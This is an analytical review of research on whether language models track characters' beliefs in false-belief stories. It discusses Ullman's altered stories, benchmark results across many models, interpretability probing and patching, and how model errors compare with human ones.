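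The model must also use the representation as a belief. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a belief must drive behaviour in a way that fits its content, not just carry information. The best evidence of use comes from patching experiments by Prakash and colleagues and from Steele and colleagues' finding that deleting a few directions destroys a model's ability to answer belief questions. Neither study tested the direction that a protagonist probe finds. Zhu and colleagues steered along that direction alone and saw almost no effect, so the signal researchers can decode may not be the one the model uses. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether what they found counts as a belief.

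Requiring an edit's effect to fit the content of the belief is also stricter than requiring the edit to change an answer. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone who wants to stay dry in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If an edit makes the model treat "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, the model should recommend the newspaper. The equivalent for Noor would be an edit to the model's representation of her belief that changes its prediction of what she will do, given that she wants to serve oat milk. The Forward Action results come closest to testing this. In them, the steered Llama-2-13B-chat got both stories right in only 54% of pairs, the same score as models that seem to have picked one letter every time.

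## Which step fails when a small change breaks the answer

To answer correctly about Sam and the transparent bag, a model has to infer that she can see the popcorn and therefore thinks the bag contains popcorn. If the question is about her behaviour, it must also predict what she will do given that belief. Finally, it must report her belief and not another word from the story, such as the "chocolate" on the label. A mistake at any of these steps can produce the same wrong answer. To find the faulty step, researchers have supplied one step at a time in the text and checked whether the answers improve. Most of the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest, but the method would work on any model.

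### From looking to knowing

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues used 14 stories about transparent containers from the set that Shapira and colleagues wrote. In one, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model must complete "She loves eating" with one of the two foods. Anna can see the ice cream, so that must be what she loves.

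The SCALPEL method adds to the story an inference that a human reader would make without help. If the score rises, the model had probably failed to make that inference. The researchers collected 20 answers per story, or 280 for each version of the text, from 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
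| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| The text adds that anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She then looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She then looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She then looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

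Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, which counts against Kosinski's suggestion that the model failed because it didn't understand transparency. Keller and Eisenmann similarly suggest that a model trained only on language has never seen a transparent bag. If that were the whole problem, stating that anyone can see inside the bag should have helped.

Stating that Anna looks at the container helped, but both models still chose the label more often than the contents. GPT-4 reached 90% only when the story added that she recognises what is inside. Its score rose in nearly all of the 14 stories, so the gain doesn't come from just a few easy ones. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise its contents.

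The added sentence supplies a missing inference, but it also nearly states Anna's belief, because if she recognises what is inside, she knows it is ice cream. GPT-4 scored 90% with this sentence, so it could handle the steps that come after the belief, including inferring from her delight which food she loves. Its mistake in the original version was probably in an earlier step, inferring what Anna knew from what she could see.

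Part of the gain may also come from drawing attention back to the contents. The last two versions in the table test this. "Visualises what is inside" mentions the contents without saying that Anna knows what they are, and it raised GPT-4's score to 56%. The other 34 percentage points seem to depend on the word "recognises". GPT-3.5 barely beat guessing even with that word, so it must have had another problem.

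Pi and colleagues also argue that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because their reworded stories are no closer to the familiar test than the ones it failed. This argument is only partly convincing, because a model might give the familiar ending by default and abandon it only when the text contradicts it strongly enough. The phrase "recognises what is inside" contradicts that ending much more directly than "transparent" does.

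### Keeping track of who saw what

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested perception and belief separately in *Perceptions to Beliefs*. They took 600 questions from ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories about moved objects, and recorded which characters perceived what each sentence described. Half the questions were about false beliefs, and some asked what one character thinks another thinks.

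In the first test, eight models had to list the characters who perceived each sentence. In the second, they received the correct list and answered the usual question about where a character will look. In the third, the researchers deleted every sentence that character had not perceived, then asked the same question. The table shows the results on false-belief stories for the five models that took all three tests.

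| Model | Listed who perceived each sentence | Answered from the story alone | Answered with the correct list | Answered after the deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95% | 78% | 72% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 90% | 86% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89% | 28% | 38% | 99% |
| Llama-3-70B | 72% | 80% | 32% | 98% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 92% | 60% | 61% | 97% |

Claude 3 Sonnet is the clearest case. It usually identified correctly who had perceived what, yet it got most of the belief questions wrong, even when given the correct list. Jung and colleagues conclude that models are good at inferring perceptions but poor at inferring beliefs from them. They attribute this to weak *inhibitory control*, the psychological term for the ability to ignore irrelevant information, because the models did much better once that information was removed.

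The input format may also have lowered some scores. Llama's score fell from 80% to 32% when it was given an additional, correct list in JSON, a data format, with the perceivers' names after each sentence. The scores in that column therefore probably underestimate how well some models can infer beliefs from perceptions.

The deletions also make the task much easier. If Lucas saw the boots in the cupboard and missed their move to the pantry, the shortened story mentions only the cupboard, so a model can answer correctly without considering what Lucas believes. The high scores show that models go wrong when the text contains two competing locations. Weak inhibitory control could explain this, but so could other problems in choosing between the locations.

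These results don't show that models would notice what Sam can see. The prompt told them to assume that characters perceive everything in their own location and nothing elsewhere, so they only had to track who was in which room. Sam is next to the bag in both the original story and Ullman's version. The difference is whether she can see through the plastic, which a rule about rooms doesn't cover.

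### From a belief to an action

A model can also get the belief right and the action wrong. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SimpleToM* with 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday situations. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't describe what Mary sees or believes, so the model has to infer that she can't see into the can.

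Each story has three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that all three human annotators accepted as valid.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 50% | 15% |
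| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98% | 67% | 25% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 64% | 40% |

Even GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since replaced, predicted the wrong behaviour in more than a third of the stories. The wrong option was always what Mary would do if she knew about the mould. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, it made the same mistake, assuming in its reasoning that the neighbour knew or suspected there was a snake.

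When the prompt reminded the model of its own answer about awareness, GPT-4o's score on behaviour rose from 50% to 83%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 67% to 97%. General instructions to consider everyone's mental state hardly helped. So these models could use the fact that Mary doesn't know about the mould once it was in the prompt, but without the reminder they often failed to work it out or apply it.

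The awareness scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because every story is about someone who doesn't know the key fact, so the right answer to the first question is always "no". A model that always answered "no" would score 100%. The test has no true-belief controls, such as a version in which Mary opens the can and looks inside. Gu and colleagues describe a gap between inferring someone's mental state and applying that inference, but with only one kind of story we can't be sure how well the models inferred mental states in the first place.

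The judgement question has a different weakness, since someone could reasonably say that buying mouldy chips was a bad choice regardless of what Mary knew. The behaviour question is better evidence, because a shopper who doesn't know about the mould can't report it.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the language. Similarly, a model might understand beliefs but fail a test because of something else the test requires.

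Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, showed that models scored lower on analogies, reflective reasoning, word prediction and judgements of grammar when the method of testing was more demanding. The gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) adds that a demand can be trivial for people but not for a model. For example, some letter-sequence puzzles involve counting, so a model that fails them may still be able to reason by analogy.

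The probing work contains a clear performance error. In the story about Kofi and the storm, Mistral chose the wrong option letter but then correctly wrote what Kofi believed. Anyone who graded only the letter would have missed that Mistral had identified his belief.

The failure on the transparent container is harder to excuse in this way. Knowing what "transparent" means is a side demand of the test, but explaining the word didn't help. GPT-4 seems to have missed the inference that someone who looks at a thing usually knows what it is. That inference is much closer to theory of mind itself, and Pi and colleagues call such inferences arguably crucial parts of it. A model that stored and reported beliefs perfectly but couldn't work out what people learn by looking would lack much of what the test is meant to measure.

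The gap that Hu and Frank found also does not explain failures on the altered transfer stories well. Side demands should hurt more capable models less, yet GPT-4 did worse than an older GPT-3 model on several of these stories.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests another way to separate competence from performance, in which a model's competence is the probabilities it assigns to text and its performance is its answers to questions. By that standard, GPT-3.5's mistake about the transparent bag was a failure of competence, because Ullman measured the probabilities directly and found 95% for "chocolate". The same paper cites an objection from Katzir, who thinks that a language model's behaviour "directly reflects" its competence. On that view every failure is a failure of competence, which is hard to accept given Mistral's answer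 about Kofi.

Beliefs decoded from a model's internal representations can look like evidence of competence even when the model performs poorly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* takes the results from Zhu and colleagues to mean that models can recognise that a protagonist's belief differs from their own, although Mistral answered only a third of the false-belief questions correctly. That interpretation may be fair for Mistral, but it doesn't work for GPT-3.5, which made the opposite mistake.

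### Two errors in opposite directions

| Story and model | What is true | What the character believes | The wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor misses the milk swap (Mistral-7B) | almond milk | oat milk | almond milk |
| Mary buys the chips (GPT-4o) | mouldy | fine to eat | she reports the mould |
| Sam finds the transparent bag (GPT-3.5) | popcorn | popcorn | chocolate |
| Mark moves the cat himself (GPT-3.5) | box | box | basket |

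In the first two stories, the model treats a mistaken character as if she knew the truth, and in the other two it treats a character who knows the truth as if they were mistaken.

In Mistral's defence, it may have represented both Noor's belief and reality, but based its answer on reality. Steele and colleagues saw a similar bias towards reality in a model with three billion parameters. When the text contained two colours, the model answered 28% of their questions about nested beliefs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between those colours at random. When the text contained one colour, it scored 94%.

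A pull towards reality would have helped GPT-3.5 with the transparent bag. The bag contains popcorn, so the model could have answered correctly without considering Sam's belief. It might still have represented her belief correctly and failed to use that representation. But then something other than a pull towards reality must have overridden it, and we can't tell what from evidence about Mistral.

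When Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral, it got more false-belief stories right but began to make the same kind of mistake as GPT-3.5, treating some characters who had noticed a change as if they had missed it. The same steering would probably make a model more likely to say that Sam expects chocolate.

Models can also have different biases on the same set of stories. In the ToMi questions that Jung and colleagues used, GPT-4o answered 90% correctly when the character was mistaken but only 64% when she wasn't. Llama-3-70B scored 80% and 45%. Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed the reverse pattern, with 28% and 89% for Claude and 13% and 69% for Gemini. We can't tell from the scores which wrong answers the models gave, but we would expect this pattern if GPT-4o and Llama tended to answer as if characters were mistaken while Claude and Gemini tended to report reality.

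The wording of the question may contribute to GPT-4o's errors. It scored only 66% on true-belief stories even after the researchers deleted everything the character didn't perceive. An older method called SymbolicToM also gives the model only what the character knows, but changes "Where will Bob look for the celery?" to "Where is the celery?" GPT-4o scored 100% with that method. The two methods differ in other ways, but asking where someone will *look* may suggest that they will look in the wrong place.

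*Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that searches for mechanisms inside other models, reports two separable groups of attention heads, each linked to a different mistake. In one mistake, the model's own knowledge overrides what another person believes, as when Mistral answers "almond milk". In the other, someone else's belief distorts the model's judgement of the facts. Neither matches the error on the transparent-bag test, where Sam has no mistaken belief that could distort the model's judgement.

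### What the activations should show for the transparent bag

Nobody appears to have published a study that probes or patches a model on Ullman's altered stories. The nearest work uses simpler texts. Steele and colleagues designed theirs to rule out the shortcuts that Ullman's changes expose, such as repeating the last colour mentioned. In one of their experiments, which tested only the model's answers, a text states that a character believes an object is one colour, and someone then paints it another. GPT-4o-mini gave the new colour 91% of the time if the character saw it being painted and usually gave the old colour if she didn't.

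Sahin and colleagues did examine a model's internals, and one of their stories is a little like Mark's phone call to John. In it, Alice dyes her hair violet, and in the true-belief version she calls Jennifer to tell her. But the researchers have not tested whether the attention heads they found also control answers in more varied stories, such as those from ExploreToM.

Their method, together with probes, could still show which step fails when a model answers "chocolate". The table lists what each explanation predicts. The divergence signal here marks Sam's belief as different from reality.

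| What went wrong | Signal that Sam can see the popcorn | Signal for Sam's belief | Divergence signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model missed that she can see inside | absent | chocolate | strong |
| It registered that she can see, but not what she would conclude | present | chocolate | strong |
| It formed the right belief but reported another answer | present | popcorn | weak |
| It followed the familiar story | present or absent | chocolate, or nothing clear | strong |

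If the model represented Sam's belief correctly, a probe should find "popcorn" in the middle layers, and the divergence signal should be about as weak as in a story where Sam opens the bag and looks. The mistake would then have to come later. The router described by Steele and colleagues might mix up belief and reality, but that could not produce the wrong answer here, because Sam believes the bag holds popcorn and it does. The model would have to pick up the word on the label instead. A later mistake is therefore less likely for Sam than it was for Noor, though not impossible.

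The other explanations predict similar signals at the end of the prompt, so probes alone may not separate them, but patching could help. An experimenter could take activations from a story that says Sam sees the popcorn and insert them where the altered story describes the bag. If the model had only missed that Sam can see inside, its answer should change to "popcorn". If it doesn't connect seeing with knowing, or is following the usual story, its answer should stay "chocolate".

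An unfamiliar story could distinguish those two cases. Suppose an inventory lists a glass tank as full of eels, but it contains crabs, and Priya is standing in front of it. A model that doesn't connect seeing with knowing should answer that Priya expects eels. A model that has only learned how stories about mislabelled bags end might correctly answer that she expects crabs.

A model's written reasoning provides some evidence for the familiar-story explanation. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) quotes a model that gets an altered story about a flower wrong after writing "This is a classic false belief task". The paper gives a different explanation, that the model needed to picture the scene to notice why the change mattered. Either could be right, since written reasoning does not always accurately show how a model reached its answer.

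The same paper contains a case that looks more like a correct belief followed by a wrong answer. Jake has put toys in a box and given it a false label, "nike shoes". The model correctly infers that he knows the box contains toys, but its reasoning then strays to whether the statement that he is delighted is false. The model may fail at different steps on different stories, even in the same kind of test.

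The divergence signal is harder to interpret here than in the stories about Alice and the truck, because the label on the transparent bag is still wrong even though Sam's belief is not. Since the signal also responds to photographs and copied lists, it might respond to a false label too. A strong signal could then mean that the model represents Sam as mistaken, or only that it represents the label as false. The model might even answer wrongly because it detects that something in the story is false and attributes the mistake to Sam. Researchers could test this by comparing the signal when the question is about Sam with the signal when it is about the label.

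A patching test should also avoid copying the answer from one story to another. The experimenter could start with the transparent bag of popcorn, which the model wrongly answers with "chocolate". The replacement activations would come from a story in which Sam opens a bag labeled "popcorn" and sees chocolate inside, so the right answer is also "chocolate". If swapping in only the divergence heads' activations makes the model answer "popcorn" about the transparent bag, the swap can't have copied that answer from the other story. The result would mean that the later steps work and that the model went wrong in deciding whether Sam was mistaken.

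This requires an open model that still fails the altered stories but passes the controls. Researchers would also have to check their probes on altered stories that the model answers correctly. A probe trained on "Noor sees" and "Noor does not see" might detect nothing in a sentence about clear plastic, even if the model correctly represents that Sam can see the popcorn.

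## Whether the failures persist in current models and occur in people

Models that write out their reasoning before answering now pass most stories of the kind that GPT-3.5 failed. They still fail some, and it is often unclear how people would answer the same stories.

### New stories on the old principles

Ullman's altered stories may be in newer models' training data. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), Ian de Haan and two colleagues therefore wrote a new story for each of Ullman's eight changes. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini, and tested Claude both with and without reasoning. A right answer with a right explanation received full marks. An answer received half marks if it was close or if the model changed it when the researchers asked why.

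| Change to the story | Claude | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box is see-through | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| The character cannot read | 100% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| A friend has told him what is in the box | 100% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| He filled and labeled the box himself | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| A flower moves from a clear bag to an aquarium | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
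| A flower moves from *on* a chest to *on* a suitcase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Someone phones him about the move | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Each figure is the average score on two questions about one story, so small differences mean little. The paper gives no scores for the eighth story, about the character who moved the flower.

Models have improved on stories with a see-through box. Pi and colleagues found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 got about 20% of these stories right, even when the text added that anyone could see inside. The new story contains a similar hint, and three of the four reasoning models got a perfect score on it.

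The two flower stories are harder to interpret. In both, Adu leaves for school, Lin moves the flower, and Adu walks back into a room where the flower is in plain view. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, where he had left it. The researchers attribute this answer to models' difficulty in picturing the scene.

But both stories end by stating that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, the same sentence that made Ullman's cat stories ambiguous. Claude called this "the key point" in its written reasoning. The reasoning models passed the phone call story, which includes the sentence but also states that Adu believed what Lin told him. Removing the sentence from the flower stories would show how much of the failure it causes. The researchers also have no human scores for these stories, so we don't know how many people would say that Adu goes to the chest.

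### More reliable, or more able

The researchers conclude that reasoning makes models better at finding answers they could already reach, and doesn't give them a new kind of ability. They take this idea from Yang Yue and colleagues, who found that reasoning training mostly helps a model reach solutions that its base model can already produce given enough tries.

Claude's results fit this view. On the five stories that the reasoning models mostly passed, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without. In one answer without reasoning, it said that Jake, who had just put toys in a box and labeled it "nike shoes", believed the box contained shoes. It corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

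However, the researchers acknowledge that Claude with its reasoning off is not a base model. For future work, they propose a better comparison, in which R1 and its base model each get several tries and pass if any try succeeds. This would work less well for a question with two possible locations than for mathematics, where lucky guesses are rare. A model guessing at random between two locations would be right at least once in four tries 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), so the test would also have to score the explanations.

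The distinction also matters less here than in mathematics. Muchovej and colleagues expect a theory of mind to work across different situations, so by their standard, a model that becomes more reliable has gained part of what it lacked.

### Reasoning and true beliefs

More reasoning can also make a model more likely to treat characters as mistaken. The same paper reprints scores that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues collected on a paraphrased version of ToMi.

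| Model | False belief | True belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on questions about false beliefs but much worse on those about true beliefs, and its average stayed the same. Kim and colleagues suggested that greater reasoning effort goes with worse answers about true beliefs. That holds for o3-mini, but De Haan and colleagues point out that o1 did better on true beliefs with more effort. Even at high effort, though, o1 answered just under half of the true-belief questions correctly.

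GPT-4o tends to answer here according to reality rather than the character's belief. On the original ToMi questions that Jung and colleagues used, however, it did better when the belief was false than when it was true. The two tests differ in several ways, so paraphrasing may not explain the difference, but a model's bias can evidently change from one test to another.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found a similar trade-off in 17 open models. Larger models did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. Scores depended heavily on wording. Ending a story with what John "thinks", rather than where he "goes to get" the object, raised scores when John was mistaken and lowered them when he wasn't.

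The researchers offer a linguistic explanation. A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say that Alex *knows* it, so saying "Alex thinks" suggests that Bo may not have gone. Models could have learned to treat "thinks" as a sign that belief and reality differ. Training models to follow instructions weakened the effect, but further training for reasoning strengthened it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues directly measured the probabilities the models assigned to the two locations, so the models wrote no reasoning first. The bias therefore seems to come from the training itself and not just from the reasoning a model writes before answering.

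### Longer stories with no familiar plot

In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) avoid familiar plots altogether. Their program, StorySim, writes stories by fixing a few key events and filling in the rest at random. They have since added newer models to the paper, including GPT-5.4, which they tested in March 2026.

In the main comparison, characters move between rooms for 100 events. Bob, Charlie and Alice meet, Charlie later sees Alice somewhere else, and Alice then moves again alone. The models have to say where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. A matched question has the same answer but mentions no beliefs. It asks where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her.

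In StorySim, every model did far worse on the belief question than on the matched one. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 differed by only 9 percentage points on the belief question, despite being about two years apart. In ExploreToM, by contrast, GPT-4o did worse on questions that had the same answer for every character. Losing track of events can't be the whole problem in StorySim, because models that fail the belief question can often answer the matched one. But the matched question also specifies which event to look for, while the model has to work that out for the belief question. Some of the gap may come from this extra search and not from reasoning about minds.

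Models made different kinds of errors in a related set of StorySim tests. GPT-4 often replied that it didn't have enough information, and R1 often ran out of space while reasoning, so those responses couldn't reveal a mistaken belief. When models named a wrong room, it was most often the one where the characters first met. This is neither a bias towards reality nor the usual false-belief answer, since Bob saw Alice leave that room.

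GPT-4 and R1 both scored 100% on a five-event version of the familiar Sally and Anne story, but 75% and 87% on random stories of the same length. Getachew and Saparov take this as a sign that the classic story is no longer a good test. That seems right, although random plots may also be harder to follow for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

Twelve students each answered 50 StorySim questions and averaged 96%. Their questions varied the gap between the last time one character saw another and the other's next, unseen move, while the comparison above kept this gap fixed. The result shows that people can follow such stories, but it isn't a human score on the same test.

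### Writing down the belief after every sentence

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) use a broader set of alterations in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*. They wrote seven basic scenarios and changed them in up to ten ways, five taken from Ullman and five new. In one new story, Esther shakes a gift box and realises that it holds small sweets, perhaps truffles or liquorice. Her parents' card says they are sure she will like the present, and she has told them that truffles are the only sweets she enjoys. She should therefore expect truffles, although the box contains liquorice.

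Six open models answered each question directly, and then again with *chain-of-thought*, which means writing out intermediate steps first. For these steps, the model had to write down what the character believed after each sentence of the story.

| Story | Six models, direct | Six models, with steps | Llama-3-70B, direct | Llama-3-70B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
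| Transparent container | 39% | 44% | 43% | 57% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 33% | 24% | 20% | 40% |
| Character cannot interpret the label | 35% | 27% | 25% | 38% |
| Character filled or labeled the container | 46% | 50% | 43% | 43% |
| Question about another character | 72% | 77% | 93% | 93% |
| Object changes by itself | 56% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| Irrelevant details added | 67% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
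| Character expects a past pattern to continue | 51% | 52% | 67% | 92% |
| Known trickster gives false information | 36% | 61% | 67% | 75% |
| Character infers contents from feelings (Esther) | 38% | 26% | 50% | 57% |

Writing out steps helped most with the trickster and the unaltered stories, and hurt most when the object changed by itself or the character had to reason as Esther does. Nickel and colleagues suggest that details from early in a story, such as a character's inability to read, lose influence as the model writes down one belief after another.

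That may be true of the weaker models, but Llama-3-70B never did worse with chain-of-thought on any kind of story, so all the evidence that chain-of-thought does harm comes from the other five models. Nickel and colleagues left out models trained to reason because they couldn't make those models' reasoning follow the format. Their results therefore don't conflict with Claude's gains from reasoning freely.

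The full set has 1,088 questions, but most are controls or swapped versions. The percentages imply that each model answered only about 8 to 14 questions per kind of alteration, so one answer can change a score by 7 to 12 points. Llama-3-70B's drop from 100% to 20% when "on" replaces "in" is much too large to dismiss, but its gain from 43% to 57% on transparent containers is only two more correct answers out of 14.

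Models that wrote down the right beliefs also tended to give the right final answer, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.58. Nickel and colleagues infer that the models mostly rely on what they write. But a confusing story could lead a model to get both the written beliefs and the answer wrong, which would produce the same correlation. Changing a written belief and checking whether the answer changes too would be a more direct test.

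### How far language explains people's answers

One reason to test models on these stories is to learn about people. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains that a model's probabilities can be used to estimate what someone could learn from language alone. If they fully predict how people answer, language exposure could in principle be enough to explain those answers. If they don't, people may be drawing on something else, such as other experience or an innate ability.

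Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, applied this idea to 41 open models. They used 192 short passages about moved objects, the same set that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used. For each passage they calculated:

log odds = log P(first location) − log P(new location)

A positive number means that the model predicts the character will look in the first location. If the model's predictions depend on what the character saw, the number should be higher when he did not see the move. Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) showed this difference reliably. The models got 56.4% of the passages right on average, and the best models got 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

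The researchers then used each model's probabilities to predict the answers of 613 people, each of whom had read one passage. For every model, adding whether the character had seen the move improved the prediction, so the model's probabilities didn't capture everything that affected people's answers. The best single model accounted for 26% of the variation in human answers from one passage to another.

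This is good evidence that these models fall short of people, but weaker evidence that language can't fully explain people's performance. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size, and larger models also predicted people's answers better. The main analysis only included models up to about 32 billion parameters. A better model trained on the same text might extract more from it, so language might explain more than 26%.

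Trott and colleagues also used the models to discover that people, like the models, were more likely to treat a character as mistaken when a passage said what he "thinks" than when it said where he "looks". The size of the effect in people was well within the range found in the models. Some of the human bias on false-belief tests could therefore come from patterns in language, even if most of people's sensitivity to what others have seen does not.

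### When people fail too

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan and colleagues gave people both ordinary and altered stories. Almost everyone passed the ordinary ones. On newly written versions, only 5 of 51 people made an error, usually by giving an incomplete location such as "in the room". GPT models did badly on alterations based on Ullman's, but people also failed half of them.

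The researchers couldn't tell why. People and models might both have stuck to the familiar script or overlooked physical facts such as transparency. Ambiguous wording may be another reason.

An alteration is useful evidence of a weakness specific to models only if people find the new answer obvious. When most people miss that answer, a model that makes the same mistake may be reading the story much as they do. The most informative figure would therefore be each model's score on only the alterations that people passed.

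Human errors needn't undermine Ullman's argument about how models reach their answers, because people and models can make the same mistake for different reasons. A person might answer "chocolate" after skimming past the word "transparent". If so, adding that anyone can see inside the bag should fix most of the human errors, although it didn't fix most of GPT-4's. Researchers could test this by giving people the reworded stories that Pi and colleagues wrote.

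There is also no single human-level score, because people's results depend heavily on the conditions. People scored 83% on Trott and colleagues' passages and 96% on StorySim.

In live games, GPT-5 does at least as well as people. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while a program playing the employer chooses whether to inspect. The program adapts to what the player expects. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. It also did better than people at rock, paper, scissors when both played against programs of varying sophistication.

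People had only three or four seconds for each choice, which may have put them at a disadvantage. A player can also score higher without understanding the opponent better. When the researchers made Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the employer's choice each round, it earned more, even though its predictions were worse than chance. These games show that GPT-5 can adapt to an opponent, but they don't show whether it would notice that Adu can see the flower.

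### The models that researchers probe and the models that pass

The best scores on altered stories come mostly from closed models that reason at length before answering, such as Claude and GPT-5. The evidence for internal belief tracking comes from open models that answer immediately, most of which have 7 to 70 billion parameters.

We can't explain GPT-5's successes by pointing to lookbacks or a divergence signal, because nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it uses them. We also can't explain Claude's failure on the flower stories by saying that it represented Adu's belief correctly and then reported the wrong answer. That seems to have happened in Mistral, but Mistral is a much smaller model that made a different mistake.

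The comparison also can't show what reasoning adds, because Claude and Mistral differ in size, training data and much else besides reasoning. Switching off Claude's reasoning changes only that factor, but researchers outside Anthropic can't look at Claude's activations with reasoning on or off.

Written reasoning also changes what a probe would measure. A model that answers immediately has to represent Noor's belief about the milk in its activations, while a model that reasons first can write "Noor doesn't know about the swap" and refer back to it. A probe at the end of the reasoning might detect the belief easily just because the model has written it down, but at the end of the story it might detect nothing because the model hasn't worked out the belief yet. Neither result would be directly comparable with the probing results from Mistral or Llama-2.

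Kouwenhoven and colleagues examined both answers and activations in open models, and found a steering vector for "think" that drives the pattern in the models' answers. This supports the suspicion that the word pushes a model towards treating a character as mistaken. The finding doesn't explain failures on the transparent-bag test, because the study's test passages are ordinary stories about characters who did or didn't see an object being moved.

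Llama-3-70B-Instruct would be a good model for studying that failure. Prakash and colleagues have already mapped how it answers simple belief questions. In Nickel and colleagues' tests, it got every unaltered story right but only 43% of those with transparent containers. If it also passes the true-belief controls, researchers could patch its activations on the stories it fails.

Among models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 is the obvious candidate because it is open and failed both flower stories. It is very large, but size may become less of an obstacle. On Getachew and Saparov's belief tasks, GPT-5.4 was outperformed by Gemma 4 31B, an open model only slightly larger than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma that Sahin and colleagues examined.
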